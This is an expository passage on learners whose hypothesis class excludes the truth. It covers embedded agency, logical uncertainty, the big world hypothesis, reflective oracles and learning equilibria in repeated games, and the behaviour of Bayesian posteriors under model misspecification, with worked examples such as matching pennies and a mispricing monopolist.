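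A self-model does not need to contain an endless series of models of itself, because a program can print its own complete source code without storing a full copy of it. Such a program is called a quine. It stores a text with a gap, and instructions to print the text with a quoted copy of the same text in the gap. Emmy could likewise store a description of the world with a gap where her memory belongs, and a note that the gap contains this same description. *Embedded Agency* uses quining in its discussion of decision theory to let an agent and a universe refer to each other's source code.

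Other objections concern whether a part must be smaller than the whole. A reader commented on the online version of *Embedded Agency* that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves. Another reader replied that this works only for infinite sets, where a part can have as many elements as the whole, while real computers have finite memory. The reply is correct about literal copies, but the size of a description is less clear-cut, even in a finite world, because programs of very different lengths can behave identically. The program that describes the world might include a short version of Emmy, while the physical Emmy runs a longer version that behaves the same way and contains the whole description of the world, which makes her program longer than the world's.

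These objections defeat the claim that no part of a world can hold a true hypothesis about the whole, but they don't defeat a weaker claim. If the rest of a finite world has more possible states than a learner's memory, the learner cannot have a separate record for each of them. It can have the true hypothesis only if the world is regular enough and the learner's code happens to suit that world. Assuming realizability means assuming both conditions, and the learner cannot guarantee either from inside the world.

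### Knowing the truth without knowing what follows from it

A learner may be unable to use a true hypothesis even if it fits in memory. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent smaller than the world could know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply.

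The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, is a world of this kind. It is an endless grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. A learner can store these rules in very little space. But the state of one cell after a single step depends on a block of 9 cells, after two steps on a block of 25, and after 1,000 steps on a block of 4,004,001. Some patterns have shortcuts, but no shortcut works for every pattern, because the Game of Life can simulate any computer program.

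A Bayesian learner cannot apply Bayes' law without the probability that each hypothesis gives to the evidence. If it cannot calculate that probability, it does not know whether an observation supports the hypothesis or counts against it. The standard theory avoids this problem by assuming logical omniscience, which means that the learner knows every consequence of its beliefs. On that assumption, a learner that stored the rules and the starting pattern of its world would have nothing left to learn. A bounded learner that can state a hypothesis but cannot evaluate it is little better off than if it lacked the hypothesis.

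The diagonal argument also limits a learner that gives probabilities to the unproved consequences and updates them as proofs arrive. It shows that no computable method can give every statement of arithmetic a probability, with 1 for whatever the axioms prove and 0 for whatever they refute. Suppose such a method existed. Using the quining technique, someone could write a program that uses the method to compute the probability that the program itself outputs 1. The program outputs 0 if this probability is above one half, and otherwise outputs 1. It finishes after a finite calculation, so the axioms can prove what it outputs. If it outputs 1, the method should have given probability 1 to that output, but then the program would have output 0. If it outputs 0, the method should have given probability 0 to the output 1, but then the program would have output 1.

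The problem gets worse if the probabilities have to match arithmetical truth, not just what the axioms prove. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, as the set of statements with probability 1, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When Mercier and colleagues base the probabilities on provability instead, a formula can define them, but a computer still cannot calculate them.

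A learner could avoid these results by using a weaker language. Mercier and colleagues note that computable probabilities exist if statements may refer only to numbers below some fixed bound, though they consider this restriction too severe for a theory of scientific reasoning. It is less severe for a learner that only needs to predict its next observation. A computer could eventually answer many of that learner's questions, but it would take too long.

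A learner that keeps the richer language must assign probabilities that contradict some consequences of its axioms. Demski and Garrabrant argue that realizability then fails for mathematics too, because no hypothesis in the learner's prior agrees with all of the axioms' consequences. As the learner updates on more proofs, its beliefs can swing wildly without settling on reasonable estimates. Logical induction, a later approach, drops this kind of updating and uses bounded tests to evaluate beliefs.

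### The big world hypothesis

Some researchers assume that the world is too large for the learner and ask how the learner should then behave. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this assumption the big world hypothesis in 2024. An agent in a big world may lack the capacity for the best fixed solution. Such an agent does better if it keeps adjusting an approximate solution as its experience changes, which researchers call tracking.

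The cut-off learner shows how tracking helps. Suppose the target is again the interval from 20 up to 70, but the numbers now arrive in long stretches, some drawn only from below 20 and the others only from 20 to 100. A cut-off at 0 makes no mistakes in the first kind of stretch, and a cut-off at 70 makes none in the second. A learner that moves its cut-off soon after each change makes few mistakes, even though its class never contains the target.

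*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives the big world hypothesis a mathematical form. Earlier versions set explicit limits on the agent's memory, computation or energy use. This version instead places the agent inside an environment, such as the Game of Life, that has unlimited space, follows the same local rule everywhere and can simulate any algorithm. The agent is a machine with finitely many internal states that occupies a finite region of this environment, so the world is bigger than the agent however large the agent grows. The paper works out what follows from a big world but gives no evidence that the real world is one. Its setting also allows a short true hypothesis, since even a small machine could store the rules of Life.

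A machine with finitely many states must eventually return to a state it has been in before. Without new input, it then repeats itself, so it cannot produce a pattern whose period is longer than its number of states.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. It uses the shortest description length K from Solomonoff's prior, applied here to stretches of behaviour:

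interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Behaviour here means the agent's observations together with its actions. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because its future is simple. An agent whose future is random and unrelated to its past also scores close to zero, because the past does not shorten the description of the future. But an agent that repeats a block of 1,000 random bits from its past scores nearly 1,000, because the future takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and very few with the past available.

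Their first theorem states that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. To support the lower limit, they describe an agent that uses part of its memory to store its history and the rest to search by brute force for actions that score well. The upper limit rests on the claim that an agent cannot produce behaviour more complex than itself. This claim is less secure because their definition of behaviour includes observations, which the environment produces.

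No computer can calculate K in general, so the second theorem uses prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score is the total squared error of a frozen copy of that predictor minus that of the predictor that keeps learning. According to the theorem, an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second part follows almost directly from the definition when the predictor stops learning, because it is then the same as its frozen copy and the score is zero. If only the agent's policy for choosing actions stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular enough that a fixed predictor can predict it, and the score falls. The theorem therefore depends on a goal that rewards continual learning. An agent with a different goal might do well enough in the same big world with a fixed policy.

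In the experiments, the agent had no outside environment and observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. At every step, a neural network planned ten actions ahead. It was trained to choose actions that a linear predictor would get wrong if frozen but right if it kept learning. The experiments compared deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, with ReLU networks, which also set negative values to zero between layers. The linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing actions that moved in a slowly changing wave. Adding width raised their interactivity slightly, and adding depth raised it a lot. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable structure.

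The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten planned actions made them behave like networks of 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues note that the resulting instability may explain part of the difference. The comparison therefore mostly concerns how well each kind of network trains on this goal. The agent also had no outside environment, so there was no external source for its hypotheses to leave out.

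## When the world contains other learners

A source that does the opposite of what a learner predicts is rare in nature, but an opponent in a game may have good reason to behave that way. For a lone learner, the realizability assumption may be false, but it is coherent, because there is always some world in which it holds. Demski and Garrabrant point out in their essay for MIRI that when players try to predict one another, the assumption can be inconsistent. They compare this to mapping the final route of a road still under construction. If the builders look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, no map can be right, however much the mapmaker knows.

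### Two predictions that cannot both be right

In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each choose heads or tails. Even wins a dollar if the choices match, and Odd wins it if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. Neither program chooses at random, so each will definitely play heads or definitely play tails.

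Suppose each player predicts the other's choice and plays the best response to that prediction. Even plays the side it expects from Odd, so Odd's prediction is right exactly when both players predicted the same side. Odd plays the opposite of the side it expects from Even, so Even's prediction is right exactly when they predicted different sides. Whatever the players predict, exactly one of them is right.

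More computing power does not help. If Even and Odd each run the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes, because Even simulates Odd simulating Even, and so on. A player with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program eventually stops, could predict an ordinary program but not, in general, an opponent with the same device.

Game theorists usually avoid the contradiction by letting players choose the probability of each action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only its own. The only equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. If both expect this, both are right, and neither has a better response. But Demski and Garrabrant object that this solution relies on giving the players a description of the world. It does not explain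 how players who start out uncertain about each other could learn to expect the equilibrium.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer gave such an explanation in 1993 for players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every past move and maximises its expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less. It has a prior over the other players' strategies, where a strategy gives the probability of each move after every possible history. The theorem holds if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, and it also holds under the weaker Blackwell-Dubins condition.

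Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, with probability 1 there is a time after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The proof relies mainly on merging of opinions. Each player's forecasts approach the true probabilities, so a player that responds optimally to its forecasts ends up responding almost optimally to the others' real behaviour. The players do not need to know one another's payoffs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that this knowledge would not help the players, who do not assume that their opponents play well.

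Kalai and Lehrer give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a set round (which may never come) or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. If a player becomes fairly sure that its opponent will defect in round 10, its best reply may be to defect in round 9, which is a strategy of the same form. The best reply is always in this class of strategies, whatever the prior weights. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

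Adding a single strategy to this class can put the best reply outside it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers adding "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. For example, a player that suspects it faces tit for tat may gain by defecting and later returning to cooperation, which none of the original strategies does. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies of players who learn over that same class.

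### Why large classes seemed impossible

For a long time, the main results on this problem were negative. Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) showed that in many repeated games, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. His diversity condition, called neutrality, roughly requires that a player who considers one strategy possible also considers simple variations of it possible, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

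Matching pennies shows why diversity is a problem. Suppose both players consider the same class of strategies and can learn to predict any deterministic strategy in it. Let σ be a deterministic optimal strategy for Even, which always exists. If σ is in the class, then by diversity, so is its mirror image, a strategy for Odd that always plays the side σ does not. The mirror image beats σ in every round. But Even considers the mirror image possible and can learn to predict it, so an optimal strategy would eventually start winning against it. This contradiction means that σ is not in the class, so Odd's prior gives it no weight.

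Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result. For a large class of games, no beliefs are at once learnable, consistent and diverse. Wyeth and colleagues divide the requirements into four:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- Simple modifications of a strategy in the class stay in the class.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability. They call this purity.
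- Each player always has a nearly best response available in the class.

The theorem covers games that meet two conditions. No action is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does, and a player who must reveal its action first can guarantee itself less than one who knows how its opponent will play.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar requires players to learn more than they need to. Players can converge to an equilibrium if they can learn to predict optimal play, even if they could not learn to predict every possible strategy. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. A mirror-image strategy wins every round for Odd in matching pennies, but when both players gain by matching, it would hurt whoever used it, so the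 other player has less need to prepare for it.

A different obstacle arises when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, showed that in some games of this kind, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Prediction fails because one player's attempt to predict its opponent affects what the opponent observes, and the opponent may then change its behaviour.

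In matching pennies, the argument starts by adding to each payoff a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. A rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. With the altered payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so both players stop randomising. If they could also predict each other, they would again be making two deterministic predictions that cannot both be right. Kalai and Lehrer avoid this problem by fixing the payoffs, but real players rarely know each other's payoffs that precisely.

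### How a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano resolved the paradoxes with a new kind of oracle. A query to it consists of a program M and a number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may toss coins and may also consult the same oracle, even about itself. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if its answers O(M, p) obey two rules:

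O(M, p) = 1 if P(M outputs 1) > p

O(M, p) = 0 if P(M outputs 1) < p

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer and may choose between them at random.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. As in the earlier diagonal arguments, a fixed answer of 1 or 0 would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. Only q = 1/2 satisfies the oracle's rules. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, a case in which the oracle may randomise. The diagonal argument fails because the program cannot force the oracle to give a fixed answer. The program can narrow down its own probability of outputting 1 by asking about one threshold after another, but it can never confirm the exact value.

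The oracle also has some freedom over programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer 1 for any p below 0.3 and 0 for any p above 0.5. Its answers between those values can assign the missing 0.2 to either output. Every program, even one that may never stop, then yields a complete probability distribution.

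To choose between two actions, an agent needs only one query. Let u₁ and u₀ be their expected payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a certain program outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1. The program is written so that

P(program outputs 1) = (u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

With expected payoffs of 0.7 and 0.4, this probability is 0.65, so the agent takes action 1. If the payoffs tie, the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle may randomise the agent's choice.

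In matching pennies, suppose Even plays heads with probability r and Odd with probability s, and let heads be action 1. The formula gives s for Even's program and 1 − r for Odd's. If s were above 1/2, Even would always play heads, so Odd would always play tails, making s = 0. If s were below 1/2, Even would always play tails, so Odd would always play heads, making s = 1. Both cases are contradictions, so s must be 1/2. Similar reasoning gives r = 1/2, and the oracle supplies the randomness in both players' choices.

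Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, agents built this way play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their queries satisfy the two rules. An agent can treat its opponents as ordinary programs in its environment, so it needs no separate theory of players. However, the theorem does not involve learning, because each agent already has a program describing its world and the other agents.

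### A class that contains its own learners

Leike and colleagues build a class of hypotheses from every program that can toss coins and consult one fixed reflective oracle. They use the oracle to fill in the missing probabilities of any program that may not finish. The class contains every environment that an ordinary computer could simulate, and many more.

A Bayesian learner over this class predicts with a mixture of all the environments in it. A program with access to the same oracle can produce this mixture, so the mixture is also in the class. Normally, such a mixture is harder to compute than any single hypothesis and falls outside the class. A program with oracle access can also estimate the long-run value of each action to any desired precision. These estimates cannot settle exact ties, so the agent uses an oracle query to choose. The Bayesian agent's optimal strategy is therefore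 a program with oracle access. If one such agent plays against another, the game and the opponent together form an environment in the class, and the agent's prior gives it positive weight.

This does not guarantee that the agents learn to play well when they do not know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, where Even wins if the coins match and Odd wins if they differ. Even repeats heads, heads, tails, while Odd always plays heads, so Even wins two rounds in three and Odd wins one. Each could win every round by changing its strategy, but neither does because both have dogmatic priors, which can also mislead AIXI. The players never reach an equilibrium, even though their priors still contain a grain of truth.

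Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over this class, then for any ε above zero, the probability that a given agent is playing within ε of its best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents start out not knowing the rules or that other players exist. The result covers only situations that arise in play, since the agents may remain wrong about histories that never occur.

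The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to known repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its authors, say that it neither proved this nor constructed the required class of strategies. They provide the proof and the construction, which give a convergence result for ordinary Bayesian players in known games, without Thompson sampling. The players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had claimed they did.

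Their class avoids Nachbar's theorem because it lacks purity, meaning that it contains a randomising strategy but no deterministic version of it. They construct such a strategy, which in round t queries the oracle for the action program t would take, then takes the opposite action. Every deterministic strategy in the class is a numbered program, so in the round matching its number it takes an action that the randomising strategy never takes.

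There are two replies to Foster and Young. The class is countable, so it cannot cover payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also assign the output probabilities of programs that never finish so that heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs. These replies show that the theory is consistent, but the second makes the players' indifference depend on how the oracle fills gaps in their beliefs. Neither reply helps much when players have slightly uncertain payoffs and no oracle.

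### Agents that also predict themselves

In the work described so far, an agent's hypotheses describe its environment, including its opponents, but not the agent itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is instead a whole universe that contains the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. Its actions can then be evidence about the other agents.

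This changes how the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In standard game theory, the agent should defect, because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. The embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. It is following evidential decision theory, which means choosing the action that, if taken, would lead it to expect the best outcome. Under causal decision theory, it would consider only what its action causes, and so would defect.

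If the agents in this theory have a grain of truth, they converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can given its beliefs about the universe and about how its choices correlate with the others'. They do not necessarily converge to a Nash equilibrium.

The first half of the paper assumes the grain of truth. The second half uses reflective oracles to guarantee it for a class that includes every computable universe, with a Solomonoff-style prior that favours simple ones. This prior also gives the agent some reason to expect opponents like itself, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

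### What the oracle costs

No computer can answer every query to a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. At stage k, their program has a table of answers to the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that the table does not break the oracle's rules. It then looks for a larger table that extends this one, and backtracks if there is none. Each part of the table changes only finitely often.

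Wyeth and colleagues extend this result to games with more than two actions. They prove that some limit-computable strategies based on Thompson sampling converge to approximate equilibrium in every computable game. The proof requires prior weights that sum to exactly 1 and that a program with oracle access can calculate to any chosen precision. Solomonoff's weights generally sum to less than 1, so an agent that sampled an environment from them would sometimes draw nothing.

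A bounded learner can make little use of such a guarantee, because it never knows whether its current guess is close to the final one. The search is also enormous, with about 10^30 possible tables at stage 10, each covering only ten queries about programs that have run for at most ten steps. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents based on reflective oracles, like AIXI, need unlimited processing power and logical omniscience.

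The agents must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical and find hard to justify for humans. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players choose it. When a game has several equilibria, a shared oracle therefore also determines which one they play.

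Without an oracle, the computation a bounded learner needs can keep learners like itself out of its hypothesis class. Suppose it considers a million opponents, each of which takes up to 1,000 steps to choose a move. If it simulates them one by one, it needs about a billion steps per move. A rival with the same design also needs a billion steps, so it is not among the million. Raising the limit on each hypothesis to a billion steps doesn't help, because the learner and its rival would then each need about 10^15. Small classes with simple best replies, like the one in Kalai and Lehrer's prisoner's dilemma, can avoid this problem.

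## What happens to a Bayesian when every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian learner can keep applying Bayes' law when its hypothesis class omits the true source. Each hypothesis still assigns the data a probability, the posterior weights still sum to 1, and the log-loss bound for mixtures still holds. But Demski and Garrabrant warn in an essay for MIRI that the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be bad.

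### The posterior favours the closest hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set of hypotheses that depends on the hypothesis class, the prior and the true source. Statisticians now describe this set as the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

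The law of large numbers explains why. Suppose that the observations x are independent draws from P, and compare two hypotheses g and h. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by g(x)/h(x), so after n observations

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln( g(x) / h(x) )

The average term in the sum tends to D(P, h) − D(P, g). If g is closer to the truth, the log odds grow by about this amount per observation, and the weight on h shrinks exponentially.

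In the running example, with the interval as the target and the clerk copying the labels, the soft cut-offs at 70 and 50 have divergences of 0.35 and 0.70. After 100 observations, the log odds have moved by about 35 on average, giving odds of more than 10^15 to 1 for the cut-off at 70. The learner is then practically certain of a hypothesis that reverses the labels on a fifth of the range. A learner with an even prior over all soft cut-offs also ends up near 70.

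Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to models that a finite list of parameters cannot describe. Such theorems need stronger conditions than their counterparts for correct models. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) points out that a prior's influence fades as the sample grows, while the effect of a false model generally does not.

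The closest hypothesis in KL divergence may also be a poor choice for the learner's purposes. Suppose a lottery ticket pays a million dollars with probability 1 in 1,000, and the learner's only hypotheses put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The lower figure has the smaller divergence, 0.0014 against 0.0067, so the learner settles on it and values the ticket at $100, although the average payout is $1,000. A larger prize would increase the error without changing either divergence.

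### Two hypotheses that tie

When several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never converge, as in an example Berk gives. The same happens with a fair coin if the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4, and gives each a prior of one half.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, moving up or down by ln 3, about 1.1, with equal probability. After n flips, they equal ln 3 times the excess of heads over tails.

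To be over 99% sure of one hypothesis after an even number of flips, the learner needs the numbers of heads and tails to differ by at least six. After 10,000 flips, the difference has a standard deviation of 100, and the probability that the two numbers differ by less than six is about 0.04. So the learner is more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis with probability about 0.96. About half the time, the odds in favor of that hypothesis are beyond 10^32 to 1.

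The learner also keeps switching its favoured hypothesis, because this random walk repeatedly returns to zero. On average, the learner switches about 40 times in the first 10,000 flips and about 400 times in the first million. The switches become rarer but never stop, and between them the learner is almost always very confident.

Either hypothesis loses 0.144 nats more per flip than predicting with the true probability. An equal mixture of the two would have no extra loss, because the average of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2. The learner starts with this mixture but moves away from it as it updates. After 10,000 flips, it has typically lost about 1,400 nats more than it would have by always predicting 1/2. This is consistent with the log-loss bound, which compares the learner with the better of its two hypotheses, not with their average.

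Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a similar coin. They link it to a conjecture that such ties explain why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are often overconfident. They also show that a near-tie slows learning. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, so 3/4 is the closer hypothesis. After 50 flips, the learner still favours 1/4 about 6% of the time. If the true probability were 3/4, this would happen about once in 26,000 runs.

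### A class in which the best hypothesis loses

When one hypothesis is strictly closest to the truth, the posterior eventually concentrates on it if the class is finite, but may not in an infinite class. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which a Bayesian's error rate stays well above that of the best available hypothesis, however much data the Bayesian sees.

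In their problem, a fair coin decides each label. The input is an endless list of bits, and each classifier uses one of them as its prediction. One good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of examples. The others are always right on easy examples, and on hard ones each is right or wrong with equal chance, independently of the rest. If 70% of examples are hard, each of these others is wrong 35% of the time.

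A classifier outputs labels, not probabilities, so Grünwald and Langford convert it into a probability model in a standard way. They assume it errs at some fixed rate whatever the input, and put a prior on that rate. The assumption is false here because the other bits also carry information about the label. Even so, the good classifier with an error rate of 20% is the closest hypothesis to the true distribution in KL divergence.

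Bad classifiers come to outweigh the good one through luck. After m examples, about 0.7m of them hard, any one bad classifier has a perfect record with probability about 2^(−0.7m), so some classifier among roughly the first 2^(0.7m) will probably have one. The prior falls slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier, so the lucky classifier has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.7m). It also gives the labels a probability close to 1. The good classifier has a large prior weight, but its mistakes reduce the probability it gives the labels to about 2^(−0.72m). As m grows, the posterior therefore shifts toward the lucky classifier. That classifier will soon make mistakes, but by then another further down the list has a perfect record.

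The exponent 0.72 is the binary entropy of the good classifier's error rate μ:

H(μ) = −μ · log₂ μ − (1 − μ) · log₂(1 − μ)

The construction works whenever the bad classifiers' error rate is below H(μ)/2, where μ is the best classifier's error rate. For μ = 20%, this limit is about 36%, which gives the largest possible gap between the two rates, about 16 percentage points. Grünwald and Langford also prove that the learner's long-run average error rate cannot exceed H(μ) on any such problem, because each mistake adds at least one bit to its log loss and the log-loss bound limits the total. If the best classifier errs 5% of the time, H(μ) is about 29%.

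This failure requires a class of classifiers with infinite VC dimension and a prior that falls slowly. It also depends on misspecification, because if the good classifier's model were true, any positive prior weight would make the posterior converge on it. The sample contains enough information to avoid the failure, since a different rule succeeds with the same sample and prior. That rule adds a penalty for low prior weight to each classifier's error rate on the sample, then picks the classifier with the lowest total. Its error tends to the lowest in the class. Grünwald and Langford concede that researchers mostly use their conversion for classifiers with real-valued outputs, and they do not prove that the result extends to those classifiers.

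Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same problem in a more ordinary setting, linear regression, where the learner predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs plus normally distributed noise. In their main experiment, four inputs mattered, each with a weight of 0.1. The learner considered models with up to 50 inputs, and every model assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. This assumption was true in one version of the experiment. In the other, coin flips selected about half of the data points to have their inputs and output set to exactly zero, and the remaining points had twice the noise variance of the first version. Both versions had the same overall noise variance, and the model class contained the correct weights in both.

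The zeros led the posterior towards models with far too many inputs, even though they lie exactly on the correct regression line. Over the first 100 data points, the learner's average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The learner eventually recovered, but it needed much more data when its models could have up to 100 inputs. When the noise assumption was true, it did well with either limit on the number of inputs.

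Grünwald and van Ommen explain the result by the difference between log loss and squared error. For any single hypothesis in this class, near-optimal log loss implies near-optimal squared error, but for a mixture it does not. Their learner's mixture predicted the zeros with very little variance, and this reduced its log loss there by more than it increased it elsewhere. After about 90 data points, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single hypothesis. They call this hypercompression. A Bayesian who trusts the prior should assign a probability of at most e^(−K) to a lead of K nats over the true hypothesis, which for 30 nats is about one in ten trillion.

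If only log loss matters, this learner is doing well and needs no repair. Grünwald and van Ommen call the experiment's data "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar trouble. The results suggest, but do not prove, that the learner would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Even a learner that converges to the right value can be too confident or not confident enough in it. A 95% credible set is a range of values that holds 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is correct, then with many observations and under some regularity conditions, this range also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. In 2012, Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that this generally fails when the model is false. Jewson explains that the posterior still takes the shape of a normal distribution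 centred near the closest hypothesis, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate varies between samples.

Suppose the learner estimates an average from 100 measurements, assuming their variance is 1 when it is really 4. With a flat prior, the posterior is centred on the sample mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the sample mean itself varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. The learner's 95% interval therefore contains the true average only about 67% of the time. With a million measurements, the interval and the spread of the sample mean are both a hundred times narrower, so the coverage is still about 67%.

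### When actions shape the data

So far, we have assumed that the learner's beliefs do not affect the true source. But a learner that acts on its beliefs can change which data it sees, and the data can change which hypothesis is closest. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes where this process can settle.

They weight the KL divergence by how often the learner takes each action. If σ(x) is the probability of action x, Q(x) is the true distribution of its consequences and Q_θ(x) is the distribution under hypothesis θ, the weighted divergence is

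K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · D( Q(x), Q_θ(x) )

with the sum running over the actions. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a strategy and a belief that support each other. The strategy is optimal given the belief, and the belief puts all its weight on hypotheses that minimise K for that strategy. With several players, the conditions apply to each of them. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the beliefs must be correct.

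In one of their examples, a monopolist with no costs can charge $2 or $10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in $68 and the high price $20. The monopolist believes that average sales are a − b · price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The actual averages require a = 42 and b = 4, which are both outside those ranges, so every hypothesis the monopolist considers is false.

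If the monopolist always charges $2, the closest hypothesis is a = 40 and b = 3, which fits sales at that price perfectly. But it predicts 10 sales at $10, for revenue of $100, so the monopolist raises the price. Only two items sell at $10. Every hypothesis that fits this result predicts revenue of more than $50 at $2, so the monopolist lowers the price again and never settles on either one.

In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges $2 with probability 35/36 and $10 with probability 1/36. The closest hypothesis is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts revenue of $66.67 at either price, so the monopolist has no reason to prefer one. It actually earns slightly more than predicted when it charges $2 and much less when it charges $10. These errors cancel out, so its average revenue matches the forecast of $66.67, although it would earn more by never charging $10.

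In this example the mistake costs only $1.33 per period, but false beliefs can distort behaviour much more. Esponda and Pouzo also model an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect, and students who do badly the first time usually do better the second time, while those who do well usually do worse. The instructor's hypotheses leave out this regression to the mean. An instructor who criticises all below-average performances and praises the rest sees an average improvement of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and an equal decline after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise some good performances too. The smaller the penalty for undeserved criticism, the more of it the instructor gives.

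The AIXI agents with dogmatic priors stayed wrong because they never tried the alternatives, a problem that exploration can fix. But exploration is not enough when every hypothesis is false. The monopolist keeps trying both prices and the instructor keeps giving both kinds of feedback, yet their beliefs stay false because none of the hypotheses they consider fits what they see.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their setting, which has finitely many actions and consequences, has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the behaviour of mistaken learners converges, it converges to one of these equilibria. But Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that it may not converge.

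### What the probability of a false model can mean

A posterior of 99% normally means the learner is 99% sure the hypothesis is true. It can't mean this for a learner that knows every hypothesis in its class is false, because that learner should give each one a probability of zero. The posterior could instead mean that the hypothesis would be 99% likely if some hypothesis in the class were true. This reading is consistent, but it gives the learner little reason to act on the posterior, since the learner knows none of the hypotheses is true.

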